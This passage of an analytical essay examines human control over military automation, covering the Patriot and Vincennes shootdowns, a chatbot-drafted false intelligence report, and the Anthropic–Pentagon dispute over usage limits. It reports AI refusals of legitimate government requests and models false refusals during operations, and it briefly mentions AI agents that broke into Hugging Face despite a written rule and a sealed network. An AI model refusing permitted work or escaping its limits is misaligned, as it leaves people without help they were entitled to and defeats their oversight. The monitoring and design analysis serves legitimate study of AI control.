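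On several occasions the aid failed to prompt the students when it should have. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. On other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges plainly contradicted, and the students followed it about 65% of the time. In both cases, the students who made errors had the correct information in front of them and knew it was correct.

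A 2025 preprint by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues suggests that bad machine advice can mislead professionals too, though one might expect them to be more careful than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. The researchers randomly divided 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a course on using AI, into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose, with recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received only sound recommendations, while the other received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by roughly 23 percentage points.

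The physicians' experiment compares good advice with bad advice, so it doesn't show whether doctors would do better without AI. The answer also depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice, presumably much less than half the time.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to the lieutenant's job. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore increase overreliance if it takes people from knowing nothing to knowing a little.

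### Awareness, time and means

To stop a machine that is going wrong, an operator must notice the failure, have enough time to act, and have a working means of stopping it. His catch rate, c, is therefore roughly the product of the probabilities of these three conditions. If he notices 90% of failures, has enough time in 80% of those, and has a working switch in 95% of the cases where he has time, he stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%, of failures.

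The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had the time and means to act but did not understand their situation. Scharre (2016) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic in 2009, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots while the aircraft was still flying normally. Within 11 seconds they recognised that they had lost their speed readings, but they then misunderstood what the aircraft was doing and stalled it. They had working controls and more than four minutes before it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

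At other times someone notices the error, but someone else has the means to stop the firing. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. One missile hit its target and the other passed just behind the second jet, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that a supposed enemy missile was marked as a friendly aircraft, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), almost five minutes passed after the first report without a cease-fire order. Even an immediate order might have come too late for the first two jets, but the ship was also treating a third as a possible threat.

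Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on its policy for autonomous weapons, builds his account of operational risk around this delay. He takes control over an autonomous system to mean predicting what it will do and correcting it when the prediction fails. He counts any departure from the operator's intention as a failure, whether it comes from a broken part, a software fault, an enemy hacker or a badly chosen instruction. Grouping failures of reliability with failures of purpose makes sense for his question, because an operator watching a battery fire at the wrong aircraft has to stop it before finding out why.

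The important factor then is the system's damage potential, the harm it can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how quickly the system acts, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long the person takes to intervene.

Suppose the battery malfunctions and fires at a friendly aircraft every 6 seconds, and the lieutenant takes 30 seconds to halt it, perhaps 15 to notice, 10 to be sure and 5 to find the switch. By then the battery has carried out five engagements. To limit the number to two, he could cut his time to 12 seconds, or engineers could slow the battery to one engagement every 15 seconds. A battery with four missiles would stop at four. But if ten batteries share the same fault and all meet the conditions that trigger it, they will carry out 50 engagements in the same 30 seconds, or 40 if each has four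 missiles. Scharre warns about this multiplication because identical machines have identical software.

If the battery had to wait for the lieutenant's approval before each shot, it could not fire on five targets while he was working out what was wrong, though he might still approve the first bad one. Scharre therefore describes the person as a fail-safe who limits the damage but may not prevent the failure. Scharre also assumes that the person has enough information to make a real decision. When a driver isn't paying attention in dense highway traffic, he calls the ability to grab the wheel "merely the illusion of control".

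### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led part of the Army's response, thinks such accidents had been likely ever since crews first switched the system to automatic mode.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for destroying Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

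In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement. The Army was very pleased with the results, although there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned in an unpublished paper in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

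According to a Pentagon task force cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of the 2003 war brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that knew only the one-in-10,000 figure would trust those alarms far too much. By Hawley's count, two of 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

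Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. The British Ministry of Defence found that the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which left the crew with less outside information to check the machine's classification against.

After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had crews keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The missile's seeker found no ballistic missile where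 the track was, but it did find the F-18.

Reliability failed in both cases, because the system was supposed to tell missiles from aircraft and did not. Predictability also failed in the loss of the F-18. The officer ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending a launch. The launcher that fired worked as designed, and an engineer could have predicted the result of the order, but the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. It is hard to call this a wrong objective in the machine, because an officer who remembered the mode could have avoided the launch by leaving the launchers on standby.

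An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not ended the engagement after the launch, although a Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning obvious hindsight bias. The evidence that the board found sufficient had reached the officer within seconds, along with everything else, and his organisation had taught its crews to trust the machine.

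The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the force had gone from misuse (relying on automation too much) to disuse (relying on it too little). Hawley says it was luck that no more missiles came. He also says the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

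### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combination of radar, computers and missiles. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. About seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, authorised the launch of two missiles. His crew had told him that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

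Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, had the data Aegis recorded. The aircraft had been climbing steadily since take-off. It was inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code.

The crew's errors had ordinary causes. One operator picked up a military code, most likely from a different aircraft, because he had left his equipment pointed at the area around the airport. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so to learn whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive readings on a small display during a gun battle. The ship sent several radio warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive. Fogarty's investigators also blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected.

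Other people read the same situation differently. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, later wrote that he had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly and fired on the captain's order, so in a narrow sense the machine was reliable. The ship and its crew together were not, partly because the display made a crucial fact hard to find. Automation bias explains little here. The Patriot crews accepted a false picture from their machine, but the Vincennes crew formed a false picture themselves, even though Aegis had the right data. Telling crews to trust the computer less might have helped in 2003 but would have done nothing for Flight 655. Requiring human approval would not have prevented the shootdown either, because a person did approve the shot.

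### The report on the Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). CNN revealed in September that the intelligence report was wrong and that an AI chatbot had helped to write it.

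Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's account of the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

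The evidence is weaker than for the other two cases. CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the retellings differ on how many support each claim. Ynetnews cites four for the boarding preparations, while Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* cites two. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command, where the underlying intelligence came from, did not respond to CNN's questions, so there is no official account to compare with the sources' claims. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done had the boarding gone ahead.

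If the account is right, the chatbot was unreliable, since the analyst wanted to know what the ship was carrying and got a false answer. Nothing reported suggests that it was pursuing some other goal. The analyst could have predicted this kind of mistake, though not this particular one, because chatbot users know that chatbots sometimes invent things, and one of CNN's sources said that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The officers who read the report were less able to foresee the mistake, because the second use of AI made the unchecked answer look as if someone had checked it. They had learned how far to trust the format from years of reports by people who were supposed to have checked the facts.

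This is also the only one of the three cases in which somebody stopped the operation in time. A ship moves slowly, so officials had far longer than the seconds available to a Patriot crew, and they could call the aircraft back. But until almost the end, they did not know anything was wrong. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that outsiders do not know which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. The last check worked, which is encouraging, but that one success is little evidence of how often the earlier checks fail.

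Conditions in the intelligence agencies seem likely to make analysts catch fewer of the machines' errors. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some officials told CNN the spread of AI was pressuring analysts to produce more, faster. The agencies have no single set of rules for checking what the tools produce. Several sources said younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, which would fit Horowitz and Kahn's finding if those analysts know a little about AI but not a lot.

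According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. It isn't known whether the analyst used this platform. If even one prompt in a million led to a dangerous false report, 20 million prompts would produce 20 such reports, and officers would have to catch every one.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Sources disagree somewhat about where the fault lies when approval fails. In The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's early AI projects, says a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence.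 He also says that the military let its targeting specialists dwindle over two decades, so there may be few people left who can do the verifying. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, puts more of the blame on design, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

ARI's argument fits Patriot well. Its crews inherited an automatic mode that gave them few chances to influence an engagement, and greater diligence would not have given them more. The argument fits the Chinese ship less well, because a chatbot does not determine what its users do with an answer. The command could have required every report to state which findings came from an AI and who had checked them against the manifest. An officer reading such a report would have known what to ask before the aircraft took off.

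## Whose purpose the machine should serve

An officer checking a machine's work needs to know whose purpose to check it against. The commander and the lieutenant at the airfield have mostly wanted the same thing. When they want different things, or when the law or the manufacturer forbids something they both want, it isn't enough to say that the battery is aligned with its operator.

### An order to leave the screen

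Suppose the enemy has begun shelling the hut from which the lieutenant runs the battery. The commander orders him to switch on automatic mode at dusk, take his crew to the shelters, and leave the battery to fire until dawn at anything that meets its firing rule. She wants to save both the airfield and the crew. The lieutenant would rather stay at his screen, because two of his friends are flying tonight. The law of war requires both the commander and the lieutenant to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The manufacturer doesn't trust the firing rule without a person watching, and it sold the battery on condition that someone would always be watching.

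Suppose enemy bombers approach at two in the morning, and an hour later an airliner strays from its route and heads for the runway, transmitting its civilian code. Suppose also that this version of the battery can read such codes and can decline to act.

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, thinks a machine should carry out every lawful order. In February 2026 he demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, justified this in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* by saying that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department. A battery built on this principle runs unattended and shoots down the bombers. It also shoots down the airliner, because it leaves questions of legality to the commander, who is in a shelter.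 Hegseth could reply that nobody lawfully ordered an attack on an airliner, but then the battery needs some way to recognise when an attack falls outside a lawful order.

Anthropic holds that a developer may set limits that no customer can lift, because the developer knows best how its models fail. The manufacturer's limit prevents the air-defence battery from running unattended. This protects the airliner, but it also lets the bombers through unless the commander finds volunteers to stay at the screen or has another defence.

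Military law suggests a third approach. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a soldier may presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A battery that followed this rule would run unattended, since the commander's order is not plainly unlawful. It would fire at the bombers but refuse to fire at the airliner.

| The battery | Runs unattended | Bombers | Airliner |
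|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out every lawful order | Yes | Fires | Fires |
| Keeps the manufacturer's limit | No | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Refuses what is plainly unlawful | Yes | Fires | Holds fire, if it recognises the airliner |

The soldier's rule gives the best result here, but it is the hardest for the machine to follow. The crew of the Vincennes failed to recognise an airliner that was transmitting a civilian code, and an enemy who knows that the battery spares airliners will have his bombers transmit a civilian code too.

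### The limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The usage policy for the department's work allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the arrangement broke down. During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

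On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this line from the strategy he issued that day: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

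Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

The department denied wanting what Anthropic prohibited. According to the German broadcaster DW, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, it is unclear what the two sides disagreed about. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that they may have defined "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently. Amodei pointed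 out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Parnell could sincerely call mass surveillance illegal and still accept a clause that allowed such purchases and analysis.

Anthropic and the department also disagreed about who should decide. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the judge's summary of the department's position, which was that the department, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. On that view, the department could accept everything Anthropic said about Claude's weaknesses and still reject the limits.

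### Not reliable enough, or wrong

Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for its two limits. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about performance. He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving them. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values".

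More testing could settle only the first objection. Suppose trained crews fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft in one engagement in 1,000, and tests show that a battery run by Claude does so in fewer than one in 5,000. To show this, testers would need about 15,000 realistic trials without such a mistake. With that evidence, Anthropic could hardly keep saying that the model was too unreliable, but somebody would still have to decide whether doing better than the crews was good enough.

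The objection to surveillance would remain whatever the test results. A model that never confused two people's records would make the surveillance more complete, and so worse from Amodei's point of view. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superhuman AI, Aguirre (2025) argues more broadly that many of the dangers, including the concentration of power, would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted.

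Anthropic's reasons overlap somewhat between the two uses. The company also told the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which testers could check. And Amodei argued that autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist, a complaint about institutions as well as models. Some of the company's supporters would object whatever the tests showed. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that theologians urged an appeals court to rehear the company's case partly because Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching.

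The reason a company gives for limiting the use of its model matters to a commander because it affects how long the limit should last. If the company says the model is not reliable enough, it ought to be able to name the test result that would change its mind. No test result would answer an objection that the use is wrong, so the customer should assume that such a limit is permanent.

### The ban and the two rulings

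On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March he designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) answered that the limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and offered to keep supplying Claude to the department at nominal cost during the transition.

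Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it publicly. She also ruled that the first law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, did not apply to Anthropic. The government's conduct weakened its case. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here". Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

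The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. The second law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse tasks counts as manipulation. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but they held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

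National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reads the ruling as covering suppliers whose actions could limit functions that the government considers operationally necessary. In effect, the government as customer decides what the product must do, and a limit the developer deliberately trained in counts against the product much as a defect would.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude, and Lin's injunction against the wider measures still stands (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic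 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small number of cases on which to base a prediction.

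### Limits a commander can plan around

The department told the D.C. Circuit that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) had criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the same operational uncertainty.

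The uncertainty a limit creates depends on when the commander learns of it. If she knows when she buys the battery that it won't run unattended, she can protect the hut, train a second crew or buy a different battery. The limit makes the battery less useful but no less predictable. If she first learns of it at two in the morning, with the bombers 40 seconds away, the battery has failed her just as if its launcher had jammed.

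Anthropic announced its two limits in advance, and the department's terms had included them from the start. The limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company cannot see what the department asks Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the department has it. An officer who used Claude for a prohibited purpose would have broken the terms, but the terms could not have stopped the model in the middle of an operation.

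Claude's training can lead it to refuse requests, and nobody gave the department a list of which ones. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan column, says the appeal record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic later resolved the problems the court cited. That is to the company's credit, but a later fix does little to help an officer who needed an answer at the time. These refusals support the department's fear better than the two announced limits do.

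The D.C. Circuit's majority treated predictability and alignment of purposes together. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the majority called Anthropic's manipulation of Claude a "certainty", given the company's restrictions. But a commander can be certain that a company trains its model to refuse some requests and still not know whether the model will refuse her next one.

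A limit with exceptions can be harder to plan around than a fixed one. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 to call the company in real time if the department wanted an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, a commander could not have known whether she would get an exception until she called, and the lieutenant's 40 seconds would run out before anyone answered. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

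The accounts of one actual operation also conflict. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit relied on evidence that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms. RedState reports that press articles in the record identify the operation behind the dispute as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to the California record, an unnamed Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record does not show what the concern was or that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection. This is weak evidence that Claude would have refused, though an officer might reasonably worry about an AI supplier that asks such questions.

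The department can measure how often a model unexpectedly refuses requests before relying on it. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each model before approving it. If a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000, at random, a staff that sends it 200 requests during an operation has an 18% chance of at least one refusal. About 3,000 test requests without a refusal would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, provided the test includes as much material about violence as a real operation would.

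### Refusals that nobody can list

One reply is that a developer cannot announce every refusal in advance. Military law does not list every order a soldier must disobey, because nobody could think of them all, and any list given to a machine would have gaps, as other specifications do. If a developer promised that its machine would refuse only the listed orders, it would be promising that the machine would obey an order to commit any atrocity the list had missed.

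This is a good argument for accepting some surprises, but there could be many of them. Suppose one order in 10,000 is plainly unlawful, and a machine refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. Over 10,000 orders, it will probably refuse the unlawful one and about 100 lawful ones. A commander who sees that almost every refusal is mistaken will want to switch the function off. The rule also depends on the "critical judgment" that trained troops show every day, and Amodei himself doubts that fully autonomous weapons can yet be relied on for it.

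Whether 100 mistaken refusals are too many depends partly on how much harm each one does. If the battery objects at dusk, when the commander gives her order, she has time to explain, overrule it or make other arrangements, and a mistaken refusal delays her by only a few minutes. At three in the morning, a mistaken refusal could lead to the loss of the airfield. But the battery cannot flag the airliner at dusk, because the airliner has not yet left its route.

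## What rules and design methods can secure

The commander can decide at dusk what the battery may shoot at, where and for how long. These restrictions limit the harm it could do if an airliner unexpectedly leaves its route at three in the morning.

### Limits on target, area and time

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them, such as only where there are no civilians.

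These limits work because less can go wrong in a small place in a short time. Suppose automatic mode is on for ten hours a night, and the battery may fire at anything within 40 kilometres. If a stray civilian aircraft crosses that circle once in 500 hours, the commander should expect 0.6 of them in 30 nights, or about one every seven weeks. She then cuts the radius to 10 kilometres and the hours to four. An aircraft on a random straight course is a quarter as likely to cross a circle with a quarter of the radius, so the expected number falls to

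0.6 × 1/4 × 4/10 = 0.06

or about one stray aircraft in 17 months.

The outcome is now more predictable, and the battery's firing rule has fewer chances to do harm. But the battery is no better at telling aircraft apart, and the rule matches the commander's purpose no more closely than before. If she also forbids automatic mode during jamming, the failure rate falls too, because the battery has to classify fewer hard cases.

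This weakens her defence. An attacker flying at 250 metres per second covers 40 kilometres in 160 seconds but 10 kilometres in only 40, so the battery has much less time to fire, and to fire again if it misses. An enemy who notices that automatic mode is switched off at two in the morning will attack soon afterwards.

Limits also need something to enforce them. A drone with fuel for 20 minutes cannot fly for an hour, whatever its software does. A boundary in its software works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy may jam its satellite navigation. A boundary in written instructions is weaker still if the machine looks for ways around it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a written rule and a supposedly sealed network, and neither stopped them. The more capable a machine is, the more its commander should prefer limits that the machine cannot change.

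### Monitoring in use

Tests before delivery may not match conditions at the front, so an armed force also has to monitor its machines in use. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires the armed services to provide for monitoring to identify when a change in a weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests.

Each morning, an officer at the airfield could check which of the previous night's aircraft the identification program had mislabelled. The program labels 20 aircraft a night, or 140 a week, and normally mislabels 1% of them. The officer would suspend it after any week with at least five errors, or at least three under a stricter rule.

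| True error rate | Chance of five or more errors in a week | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | 1.4% | 17% |
| 3% | 41% | 79% |
| 5% | 83% | 97% |

With the looser rule, he would usually catch a fivefold rise in errors within a week, but a threefold rise could easily go unnoticed for two or three weeks. With the stricter rule, he would suspend a normal program about one week in six, and the lieutenant would have to do its work by hand.

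Monitoring improves reliability by shortening the time a faulty machine stays in use, and it shows the lieutenant when his old forecasts no longer apply. It works best on frequent, small errors. If the program's first serious mistake is to classify an airliner as hostile, there may be no earlier errors to count.

If the officer checks only the labels, he will record the shooting of the surrendering pilot as a success, as the battery's log did. To find a failure of purpose, someone has to compare the results with what the commander wanted, which takes longer than checking labels.

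### Machines that ask before acting

A machine that reports its uncertainty can let the operator decide the doubtful cases. This is already practical at sea. In *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives*, Devitt describes the Ocius Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that crosses the ocean by itself, with no decisions needed for most of the voyage, and switches to remote operation when it needs a person, for instance to avoid a collision.

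The battery has much less time. To work out when it should ask, let p be the probability that an aircraft is hostile, M the cost of missing an attacker and F the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft, as before. Let d be the probability that the delay lets an attacker through. If the lieutenant always answers correctly, asking has an expected cost of pdM, because the only loss comes from the delay. Firing at once costs (1 − p)F. Asking is therefore better than firing when

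d < (1 − p)F / (pM)

With the commander's weights, M = 1 and F = 4, the battery should ask about an aircraft that is 95% likely to be hostile unless the delay would let through more than about 21% of attackers. At 99%, the limit is about 4%. An enemy pilot who approaches slowly with his wheels down leaves plenty of time, so d is close to zero and the battery should ask about him even when he is 99% likely to be hostile. The lieutenant might then see that the pilot is surrendering.

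If several aircraft arrive at once, the lieutenant may not have time to answer a question about each. Suppose each answer takes 15 seconds, and the battery must fire at least 10 seconds before an attacker arrives. With a 40-second warning, he can answer two questions. If four aircraft arrive together, the battery must handle the other two without him. If it fires when it gets no answer, it is back in automatic mode, and if it holds fire, the enemy can get aircraft through by sending four at a time.

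Asking also depends on the machine detecting when it might be wrong. The most accurate agents in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues were only slightly better than chance at detecting their own errors. A program that has learned that aircraft from the west are friendly may classify the airfield's own jets, returning from the east, as hostile with near certainty, and so not ask. A machine that asks about everything is no better, because a lieutenant who has approved 200 requests in a row will probably approve the next one without reading it.

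### Designing for teamwork

Even a good question is useless if the lieutenant cannot tell what will happen when he answers it. In 2018 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, published a guide to human-machine teaming for engineers who write system requirements. Its aims include observability, predictability and directability, which mean that the operator can see what the machine is doing, foresee what it will do next, and redirect it.

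Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon's interface to indicate clearly "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". The battalion officer who told his Patriot batteries to bring their launchers to ready in 2003 might have given a different order if his screen had shown that the first ready launcher would fire at the false track. On the Vincennes, an up or down arrow beside the track would have spared the crew from comparing altitudes by hand.

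Good design mainly improves process predictability and the share of failures that the operator stops. In the earlier example, the lieutenant stopped about 68% of failures. A clearer screen that let him notice 98% of them, up from 90%, would raise this to about 74%. Showing him the battery's next action early enough to give him time to act in 95% of cases, up from 80%, would help more, raising the share from 68% to about 81%.

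These methods require engineering work and some of the operator's attention. A remote machine also has to send all this information over a link that an enemy can jam or intercept. Anyone with access to the controls can misdirect the machine, including an enemy who captures the terminal.

A display can also mislead. If it shows "high speed, direct approach" as a learned program's reason for labeling an aircraft hostile, but the label came from the aircraft's direction, the lieutenant will think he understands the program and make worse predictions than if he had seen no reason. Engineers can check an arrow against altitude data much more easily than they can check whether such an explanation is true.

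### Control by tracking and tracing

A well-informed operator with a working switch may still be unable to prevent a bad result, so some philosophers have looked for a definition of control that doesn't depend on the switch. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person controls an action if the way she decides on it is her own and responds to reasons.

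Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and recognise that others can rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

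The commander has good reason to fire at an enemy bomber and to spare her own damaged jet. The battery fires at both if their speeds and paths fit the rule, so it does not track her reasons. It would still fail this condition if the lieutenant approved every shot but his screen could not show him the difference between the two aircraft. A machine could meet both conditions without anyone steering it if it responded to the right reasons and someone who understood it had taken responsibility for sending it out.

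Tracking is close to alignment of purposes, but it also requires some reliability, since a jammed launcher cannot respond to reasons. Tracing requires a particular person who can predict what the machine will do and is willing to answer for the result. A force may therefore have to give up a machine that performs well in tests because nobody understands it well enough.

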